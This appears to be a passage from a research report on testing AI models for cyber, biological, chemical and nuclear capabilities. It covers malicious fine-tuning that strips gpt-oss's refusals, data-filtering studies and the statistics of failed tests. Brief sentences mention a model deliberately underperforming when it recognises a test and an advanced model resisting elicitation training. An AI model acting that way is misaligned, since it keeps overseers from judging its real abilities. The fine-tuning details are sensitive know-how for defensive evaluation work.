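Government testing has also become less certain to continue. In early 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The dispute therefore put at risk the partnership that had produced most of the public evidence on testing AI for nuclear risks, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

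A presidential order of June 2026 set up classified benchmarking of AI models' cyber capabilities rather than their nuclear ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency set the standard and decide which models meet it, while no outsider is in a position to catch mistakes. The paper proposes third-party assessment by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

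A nuclear version of the scheme would need the same protection even more, because so few people could spot an error in the answer key. One weapons laboratory could write the questions and another could grade the answers. The agency could then publish the name of the model, the number of questions, the elicitation methods and whether the model reached a passing score set in advance, without revealing any of the questions.

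## Fine-tuning on harmless data in cyber and in biology

Nuclear evaluators outside government can't get the material they need for a realistic test. Evaluators can have the same problem when they train a model. If the most relevant material is secret, is dangerous or has never been written down, they have to train on proxy data, and a poor proxy can make a capable model look weak.

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone could download and train further, and that OpenAI could never recall. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to fine-tune the model as a skilled attacker might. They called this malicious fine-tuning and applied the same method to cyber and to biology. No other published study appears to have applied one method to both, so this is the best available comparison of training proxies in the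 two domains.

### How OpenAI trained the model

The imagined attacker had machine-learning expertise, could collect relevant data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that leads to good results is strengthened. Part of the training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. The rest was meant to make the model better at cyber or biology.

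The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains. The scores are out of date, since OpenAI rates its current models High in biology and Critical in cyber, but the study is still useful for what it shows about the method.

### Little improvement in cyber

For cyber, Wallace and colleagues collected public CTFs and sorted them by difficulty. They trained the model on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or ungraded, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and had a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

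Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. The trained model scored three percentage points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI also used five small cyber ranges, and no model completed an attack on any of them without help. Wallace and colleagues report some successes when the models had hints, whereas the model card reports none. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference. Because the models scored zero without help both before and after training, the ranges couldn't show any improvement short of a complete attack.

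Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, ignoring useful hints and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The model had already had extensive training in this kind of general agent work, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that 264 more exercises added little. The two changes that helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding browsing, helped little in cyber. The original model never refused the cyber tasks. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

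OpenAI tried other ways to raise the scores. It trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and it had gpt-oss generate several possible next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts looked more promising. Based on a curve fitted to the results, the model would probably need about 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. Someone searching source code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed first.

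### Larger gains in biology, except at debugging

OpenAI had no equivalent of a few hundred ready-made exercises in biology, so it combined several kinds of material:

- public question sets, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, which other evaluators use as a test;
- internal question sets, one of which OpenAI had created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to draw out tacit knowledge;
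- laboratory protocols from the internet in which o3 had planted errors for gpt-oss to find;
- exercises in web research from the training of an earlier OpenAI product.

OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors because its first experiments showed that debugging was where the model trailed experts most.

Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The biggest jump was on long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it always refused, while the trained model scored above OpenAI's rough expert mark of 20%. On four of SecureBio's tests, the trained model performed about as well as o3 on average.

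Debugging remained the trained model's weak point. It still scored below the experts on both ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, and TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help on OpenAI's multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Removing refusals lets the model share what it already knows, and the browser lets it look up what it doesn't, so neither teaches it any biology. The study doesn't show how much the biology questions and altered protocols added on their own.

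### Why the same small gain means different things

Training improved gpt-oss very little at professional CTFs and left it below experts at debugging biology protocols. In both cases the developer could conclude that the model lacked the ability, but the evidence is much better in cyber.

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Easier challenges of the same kind as the test | Questions on related topics, and protocols with planted errors |
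| Effect of removing refusals | None | Large |
| Effect of the browser | Very small | Large |
| Main failure after training | General agent skills | Debugging protocols |
| What the data lacked | Undiscovered flaws in real software | Records of real failed experiments |

Poor training data is not the most likely reason that fine-tuning on college-level CTFs failed to improve the model's performance on professional ones. The training data closely resembled the test, and training on the stronger model's solutions didn't help either. The transcripts also suggest a different cause, because better CTFs would not obviously teach a model how long to wait for a slow command. Poor data could still be part of the explanation, since the training set had only 264 challenges and covered cryptography better than some other skills.

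This conclusion applies only to CTFs. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set contained no real undiscovered flaws, and the tests contained none either. The study therefore shows that OpenAI couldn't quickly make gpt-oss better at prepared exercises. An attacker who trained it on flaws in real programs might have had more success. Evaluators could check this fairly easily, because old versions of widely used software contain many flaws that nobody knew about at the time but researchers have since documented.

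In biology, the training data may not have contained what the model needed. Scientists wrote TroubleshootingBench knowing from their own work what each mistake would look like. o3 could insert an error into a written protocol, which would give OpenAI a correct answer to train on, but it had no first-hand experience of failed experiments. It also scored below the experts on both debugging tests, so the errors it inserted may not have been the ones that matter in a laboratory.

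It is equally possible that gpt-oss was too weak to learn to debug protocols from any reasonable amount of data, which would have produced the same result. OpenAI's later models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have both passed the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench, which no model had reached by August 2025. But this could be due to greater general ability, better training data or both, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

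An evaluator could separate the two explanations by paying scientists to write several hundred more protocols with realistic failures, then training the same model on a quarter, half and all of them. If the score was still rising when the model trained on the full set, a lack of data was probably limiting it. If the score levelled off early, and a stronger model trained on the same protocols did much better, the limit was probably the model's ability. This would take far more expert work than TroubleshootingBench did.

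### What outside reviewers asked for

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who researches AI and cybersecurity, reviewed the method before the release. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One of those six was to train the model on biology data closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI responded by adding the protocols with planted errors.

The training data was weakest for ProtocolQA, the test that mattered most. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the expert marks on the company's three other biology tests, so performance on ProtocolQA could decide whether a model counted as High.

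The terms of the review made better data hard to get. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. A model could alter existing protocols in that time, but scientists probably could not write and check hundreds of new ones. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

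The accounts differ on how many recommendations OpenAI adopted. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated nine of the 17 recommendations, but the table in METR's review adds up to eight. In the model card, OpenAI counts all the reviewers' recommendations together and reports that it acted on 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent. The difference between eight and nine in METR's review matters little, because "adopted" covers anything from a clearer sentence in the paper to a new set of training data.

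The more important disagreement is about the threshold for calling a model High. METR considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for that decision, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders could therefore see that the trained model fell short of experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether a slightly better score would have changed the decision to release it.

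That decision also relied on a comparison with other open models. OpenAI found that at least one of them came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already download. The other models had not been maliciously fine-tuned, so the study probably understated what they could do, which strengthens the argument that gpt-oss adds little risk. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a large step. They conclude in the version for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

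### Training on the text that a filter removed

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To check whether this had weakened the model, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues took this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by adding more biology data. But the two models also differed in other ways, and nobody trained gpt-oss on the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues list such training among the things that might have raised gpt-oss's scores.

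In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled version of the experiment on much smaller models. They trained several language models from scratch, identical except that documents on hazardous areas of biology were filtered out of some models' training data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents, and the filtered models were as good as the unfiltered one at unrelated subjects. They then trained the filtered models on about 24,000 scientific documents of the kind the filter was designed to remove.

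The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps. But 10,000 steps isn't much for a serious attacker. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost of such a training run at about $50 if the data is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker's main obstacle would be collecting good data rather than paying for computing.

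The researchers' most useful result for evaluators came from training the same models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. Models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training quickly regained it, while the filtered models did not improve. Unrelated training can therefore bring out an ability only if the model already has it in a suppressed form.

This suggests a quick first check, which is to train the model on something irrelevant and see whether its score on a dangerous subject jumps. If it does, the ability was already present and the earlier score was too low. If it doesn't, the model may really lack the knowledge, and only training on something much closer to the target will show how easily it could learn. The biology results for gpt-oss fit the first pattern where refusals had masked the model's knowledge, but its weakness at debugging remained after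 the refusals had gone.

One weakness of the test in *Deep Ignorance* is that it uses the biology part of WMDP, on which simply choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Some shortcuts still seem to have survived, since training the filtered models on deliberately false biology text often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them to guess. A higher score after training on a proxy therefore does not prove that the model has learned anything an attacker could use.

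The withheld documents were also a proxy, since they were published papers on topics close to dangerous ones. Making a hazardous collection would take rarer expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is poorly understood how much more a model would learn from one.

A model can also use information it has not learned. The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This probably helps explain why a browser helped gpt-oss so much in biology. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without a search tool may therefore measure only what the model remembers.

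### Models that read genes and proteins

Some AI models learn from gene or protein sequences instead of human language. Developers of several such models have left viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. Most of the missing sequences are public, so researchers can train one copy of a model on harmless sequences and another on the withheld ones, and compare the two directly. Evaluators of laboratory know-how can't make this comparison, because much of that know-how has never been written down.

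Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, using Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. They fine-tuned one copy on 110 genomes of viruses that harm people and a control copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then measured how well each copy predicted the next letter in 12 genomes of human viruses that neither had seen. Their measure was perplexity, which is 4 for a model that guesses at random among the four letters of DNA and lower for a model that predicts better.

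The original model had a median of 3.83, the copy trained on the harmless viruses had 3.73, and the copy trained on the withheld kind had 3.55. All three are close to what guessing would give, and the difference between the two trained copies was not statistically significant. The copy trained on the withheld kind reached 2.16 on its own training genomes, so it had learned far more about the viruses it had seen than about viruses in general.

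A second test measured how well the models could pick out mutations that would help a virus escape the immune system, using a virus none of them had been trained on. The original model and the copy trained on harmless viruses did no better than chance. The copy trained on the withheld kind of virus scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. An evaluator who had used only the harmless viruses would have missed this modest ability. The study can't show how much of the lost ability came back, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data to compare against.

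A training proxy's usefulness also depends on how closely it is related to the target. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, trained Evo 2 on groups of related viruses, leaving one out each time. If the missing virus had close relatives in the training data, the model soon predicted its sequence about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When the training data included only more distant relatives, the model's predictions improved by about 20% in one case and not significantly in the other. A failure after training on distant relatives is therefore little evidence of how well training on closer ones would work.

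Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 had some of the supposedly missing ability from the start. They fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, using measurements from real viruses, and this statistical model predicted the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered model did. Evo 2's ordinary output had shown almost none of this ability. Filtering can evidently leave hidden ability in a DNA model, although the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no sign of it when trained on encyclopaedia articles.

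Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for Evo 2. They built protein models of several sizes, each in a filtered and an unfiltered version. They trained the largest pair on the same laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, then tested how well each model ranked mutations in viral proteins. The table shows how far the filtered model fell short of the unfiltered one after this training. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

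| Training of the filtered model | Shortfall on viral proteins |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.116 |
| Measurements from non-viral proteins only | 0.091 |
| Measurements from viral and non-viral proteins | 0.063 |
| Withheld viral sequences first, then either set of measurements | 0.003 or less |

How much the harmless measurements helped depends on the comparison. Training the filtered model on them closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model, measured before either had extra training. The mixture that included viral proteins closed 82%. But the unfiltered model also improved when trained on the same harmless measurements, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth when both received them. On a second set of viral tests, less closely related to the training data, the harmless measurements closed 33% of the original gap and the mixture closed 51%.

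Both ways of counting are legitimate. Harmless data can restore 63% of the lost performance, but an evaluator who used it alone would still miss the remaining shortfall of 0.091. Only fine-tuning on the withheld sequences brought the filtered model level with its twin, and for the largest model this took less than $80 of computing.

These results come from one family of protein models, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the exact percentages could change if the experiment were repeated. The results also measure only how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, which falls far short of being able to make a virus. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chemistry, where harmless training data improved models' performance on hazardous tasks, but by less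 than harmful data did.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from the two Evo 2 studies that leaving data out of training slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them if the data is public. Public data also helps evaluators, who can train on the withheld material under suitable safeguards and find out what the harmless proxy missed. The Evo 2 studies make it more plausible that gpt-oss failed at debugging for lack of the right data. They can't confirm it, because predicting sequences is very different from working out why an experiment went wrong.

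### Newer open models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the gpt-oss study on an open model from 2026. The old results are a poor guide to current models, particularly in cyber. OpenAI blamed most of the failures on poor general agent skills, which have since improved greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed AISI's main cyber range, whereas gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's five smaller ones unaided. On short cyber tasks, the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months.

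Training could also add more to a model with better agent skills. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a model that never completes a range has nothing to learn from unless the evaluator also rewards partial progress, while a model that succeeds one time in ten can be trained to succeed more often. The small gain from training on 264 CTFs in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the same training would add little to a stronger model today.

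A repeat of OpenAI's study would be most informative if it kept the two domains and changed the data. In cyber, that would mean adding real flaws from old versions of software and a cyber range that scores partial progress. In biology, it would mean adding expert-written records of failed experiments. The evaluator should also report separately how much is gained from removing refusals, providing a browser, and training on the subject. OpenAI's study gives the combined effect and a judgement about which parts mattered most, so another developer can't tell whether collecting better biology data would be worth the cost.

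## Deciding how much a failed test proves in each domain

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because the model had failed important tests even after malicious fine-tuning. How much such a failure should reassure anyone depends on the test, how hard the evaluator tried to make the model succeed, and how likely the model seemed beforehand to have the ability.

### Six steps for judging an inability claim

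1. Name the target task. "The model can't help with biological weapons" is too vague to test, because growing a virus and producing it in quantity are different tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* specifies an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for flaws in critical national infrastructure. It recommends starting with the easiest attacks that would cause serious harm, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

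2. List what the proxy omits, from the knowledge it requires to the physical skills. A route to the harm that nobody thought of is also an omission. *Declare and Justify* suggests that evaluators may be able to cover the routes open to human attackers, but sees no way yet to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which could find routes that people would miss.

3. Decide which way each omission biases the result. A cyber range without defenders is too easy, which makes a failure on it more convincing. A two-hour limit makes the range too hard, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of time. When omissions point in different directions and nobody has measured their size, the failure is weak evidence.

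4. Check elicitation. The sub-claim in *Safety Cases* that fine-tuning reliably brings the ability out can be false for several reasons. The model might be able to do the task by a method that the training examples don't show. The examples may be too few or too similar, or the training run may simply go wrong. A very advanced model might even resist the training. The guide considers copying good examples a better check than reinforcement learning, which strengthens successful behaviour only if the model happens to try it.

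5. Look for outside confirmation. A failure is more convincing if a second team, using its own methods, can't get the model to succeed either. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on a software-flaw benchmark, for example, came from a different team's supporting software. *Safety Cases* also recommends that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, which regulators would read alongside the developer's argument that it is safe.

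6. Set a margin. Evaluators can give the model easier versions of the task and see how far it is from the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol came so close to completing AISI's Doing Life range that its failure left almost no margin. The margin has to cover whatever users might add after release, such as better tools or further training. It also has to cover attackers with better material than the evaluator. A government might train a model on its own private collection of software flaws, for example.

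### The chance that a model is capable after it fails

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, turns these judgements into a number:

P(capable | fail) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

p is the chance, before the test, that the model can do the target task, a is the chance that a capable model fails the proxy, and b is the chance that an incapable model fails it. A failure is most informative when a is low and b is high.

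The values of a and b below are invented, and p is 0.3 throughout.

| Invented case | a | b | Chance the model is capable if it fails | Chance if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close proxy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2% | 89% |
| Written test that many incapable models pass | 0.10 | 0.40 | 10% | 39% |
| Proxy that misses the decisive knowledge | 0.40 | 0.60 | 22% | 39% |
| The same written test, after training on poor data | 0.30 | 0.40 | 24% | 33% |

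The 2% comes from counting failures among 1,000 hypothetical models, of which 300 are capable. On the close proxy, 15 of the capable models fail, and so do 665 of the other 700. Capable models therefore make up 15 of the 680 failures, or about 2%.

In cyber, the close proxy is something like a copy of a real program, if the target task is to break into that program. In biology or chemistry, the written test is something like a set of textbook-style questions. In the nuclear domain, the proxy that misses the decisive knowledge is something like a physics exam written by people without security clearances.

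The last row differs from the second only in the training, but a failure now lowers the chance from 30% to 24% instead of to 10%. This is slightly worse than using a proxy that misses the decisive knowledge. Evaluators who spend a year improving a test and a week on elicitation may therefore gain very little from the better test.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability, p. A p of 0.3 is probably too low for many abilities of the strongest current models. If p is 0.7, a failure on the close proxy leaves an 11% chance that the model is capable, and a failure on the written test leaves 37%. Two people who agree about a test can still disagree about the model because they started with different values of p. Evaluators could publish their estimates of a and b so that readers can supply their own p.

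An evaluator can estimate b by testing old or small models that clearly lack the ability, and a by testing people who clearly have it. OpenAI's expert mark on ProtocolQA shows why this is worth doing, since about four in five of the experts fall short of it. If "capable" means as good as a typical one of these experts, a is about 0.8. Even if every incapable model also failed, missing the mark would lower the chance that a model is capable from 30% to only 26%. The mark makes more sense if the worry is a model as good as the best fifth of experts.

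### Whether failing is more informative than passing

For many dangerous-capability tests, a model that fails seems probably safe, but passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the example of an imaginary developer with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The questions are much easier than real laboratory work, so the developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, and a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence that it has that skill.

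According to *Safety Cases*, developers can easily show that a model has an ability by demonstrating it on several proxy tasks, but showing that a model lacks an ability is harder because models don't always reveal what they can do.

The formula shows when each view is right. A failure divides the odds that the model is capable by b/a, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). For the written test in the table, these factors are 4 and 1.5, so failing is more informative, as Righetti's argument implies. For the close proxy, both factors are 19, so passing and failing are equally informative. After poor training, the written test's factors are about 1.3 and 1.2, so neither result changes the odds much.

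When a proxy is harder than the target, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose, again with invented values, that 60% of capable models (a = 0.60) and 95% of incapable ones (b = 0.95) fail the proxy. A failure lowers the chance that a model is capable from 30% to only 21%, whereas a pass raises it to 77%. GPT-6 Astra's working exploits against a real browser and operating system were strong evidence of capability because few models without serious ability could have built them.

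Righetti's argument therefore holds when the proxy is easier than the target and the elicitation is good. Written biology tests often meet the first condition, because answering a question is easier than doing the work. But an easy test is reassuring only while models fail it, and the leading models now pass most of these tests. Biology evaluators also need tests that are informative when models pass them, and such tests have to be much closer to the real task.

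### When a capable model rarely succeeds

A model capable of a dangerous task may succeed at it only occasionally. Suppose a capable model completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts and an incapable one never does. A capable model would fail 100 attempts in a row about 90% of the time, so a = 0.90 and b = 1. Those 100 failures would lower the chance that the model is capable only from 30% to 28%. The evaluator would need about 3,000 failed attempts to bring a down to 0.05, so ten runs on a cyber range can't rule out an attack like this.

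Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the same problem for tests that count harmful outputs, and compares an unsafe model with one that produces harmful outputs half as often. If the unsafe model's rate is 1%, getting no harmful outputs from 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. If its rate is 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

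Adding prompts is an inefficient way to fix this. Kaur calculates that if a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. But the campaign has to distinguish unsafe models from safe ones, because a campaign that breaks nearly every model of either kind provides almost no evidence.

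Several failed tests are stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than one failed test only if the model could fail them for different reasons. If a model fails two independent written tests like the one in the table, the chance that it is capable falls to about 3%. If poor training data caused both failures, the second adds little evidence and the chance stays near 24%. The same applies to a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly. Kaur points out that if the model follows one such strategy throughout, further tests can reveal only what the strategy allows, however many are run.

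Tests may also become less sensitive where the danger is greatest, because evaluators can't build good tests for the most advanced skills. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically. When the detection rate suddenly drops to 0.1 above a certain level of ability, the chance that the tests never detect that an AI system has crossed the danger threshold is 40% in one scenario and about 10% in the other. These figures are modelled, but nuclear tests written by outsiders could well lose sensitivity in this way.

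### Measuring how well a proxy predicts

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about, as blood pressure does for heart attacks. Kaur argues that AI testing should adopt medicine's rule that a substitute counts as evidence only if it predicts the real outcome in the relevant population. Medical researchers can check this by following patients until the outcome occurs.

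AI evaluators can partly check whether a proxy's findings apply to a harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring every task on features such as the expertise, time, tools and chemistry knowledge it needs. Researchers would use these scores to calculate how similar two tasks are, which would determine the safe tasks used to test the proxy. The proxy would have to predict results on those tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 before evaluators extended its findings to the harmful one.

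An R² of 0.25 is a low bar for claiming that a model lacks a capability. Suppose a proxy predicted the target task itself with that R² across many models, both sets of scores followed a bell curve, and 30% of models were capable and 30% passed. About 20% of the models that failed would still be capable, which is close to the result for the proxy that misses the decisive knowledge. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, 26% of the models that failed would be capable, barely below the 30% of all models that were capable before the test.

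In a worked example in the appendix, a harmless protein exercise has a similarity of 0.78 to a harmful planning task, which gives it an 88% chance of being a valid proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the values in this calculation for illustration. If the similarity were zero and the other values stayed the same, the chance would still be 68%, so researchers need to fit the formula to real data before anyone uses it.

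That data is hard to get. The appendix's method requires measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target task, which in biology would mean helping people attempt the harmful work. Researchers could test whether results with the gene-therapy virus AAV predict results with a second harmless virus, and perhaps with a third that is harder to grow, but they would still have to assume that the pattern holds for a dangerous one. It might not, because the harmful task may require something that none of the safe tasks do, such as hiding the work or surviving a mistake.

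The size of this unchecked step varies by domain. A software owner can authorise an attack on a real system, so cyber evaluators can sometimes check the final step directly. In chemistry, comparing harmless written problems with restricted ones would not show whether a novice could make and use a chemical weapon. In nuclear work, cleared specialists could compare public and classified questions, but outsiders would have to trust their answer.

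### One set of rules for four kinds of weapon

Most studies of uplift define a novice and a worrying result in their own way, which makes domains hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, applied one set of rules to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 527 participants had at most limited training in the relevant science, and each wrote an attack plan that nobody carried out.

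Some participants planned with a search engine alone, and others had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model then rated each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

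The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised the same measure by at least 10% of its range in both comparisons. Both increases also had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes many comparisons.

| Domain | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance that an assisted plan would lead to delivery |
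|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Not found | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | Not found | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Found | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | Not found | 26% | 8% |

The last column gives the lowest of the experts' average estimates. All four domains exceeded the researchers' 10% threshold for expert-level instruction, but only one showed material uplift. A developer who had measured only the quality of the model's instruction would have seen a warning in every domain and could not have distinguished the one with material uplift from the other three.

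The three negative results deserve less weight than the positive one. Requiring an improvement in both comparisons, and then correcting for the number of measures, makes a false alarm unlikely but a missed effect more likely, which raises a in the formula. The chemical plans did improve on operational measures when participants revised them with the model, but this didn't meet the rule. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections in safety research because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. The threshold rule tests only for a difference, and failing to find one doesn't show that the difference is small.

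However, the design could exaggerate how much the model helped with revision. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having more time. This would not exaggerate the gain among people who had the model from the start, which was the clearest sign of uplift in the radiological plans.

The nuclear exercise covered obtaining and moving nuclear material but not weapon design, so its result can't support a claim that the model is unable to help design a weapon. The radiological and nuclear results also differed, which is a good reason to report them separately.

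Amazon responded by training the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused concern and by updating its content filter. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model is unable to help, because a model that has learned to withhold help may still be able to give it.

### What evaluators should disclose

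Readers can't estimate a or b if the developer publishes only a score. STREAM lists 28 things a model report should cover when describing a chemical or biological benchmark. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, companies and non-profit groups.

Several of the items help a reader judge how hard the test is and therefore how often an incapable model would fail. The developer should give the number and format of the questions, at least one example with an answer, and the scores of human test-takers, including who they were and how long they had. Other items help the reader estimate a, the chance that a capable model fails. They include the exact version of the model tested, the safeguards that were active, the prompts and tools, the limits on computing, and the data used for any fine-tuning. It isn't enough for the developer to report that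 it used "custom fine-tuning", because the reader can't tell from that whether the training data was any good.

The developer should also state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, whether it chose them before the test, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. STREAM asks for a forecast of how the model might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. This gives the reader some idea of how long a margin will last. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, which then confirms this in the report.

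STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it honestly. A high grade means the report lets an outsider find the test's flaws, but it doesn't make a failure on the test more convincing.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the standard to check the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete description of what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

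Reed and colleagues describe a case that shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer. When SecureBio later required them to identify every correct statement, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The question sets differed slightly, but Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have hidden a real improvement because both models had reached its ceiling.

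Those reports are more than a year old, but Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that developers still don't always state what would change their conclusions.
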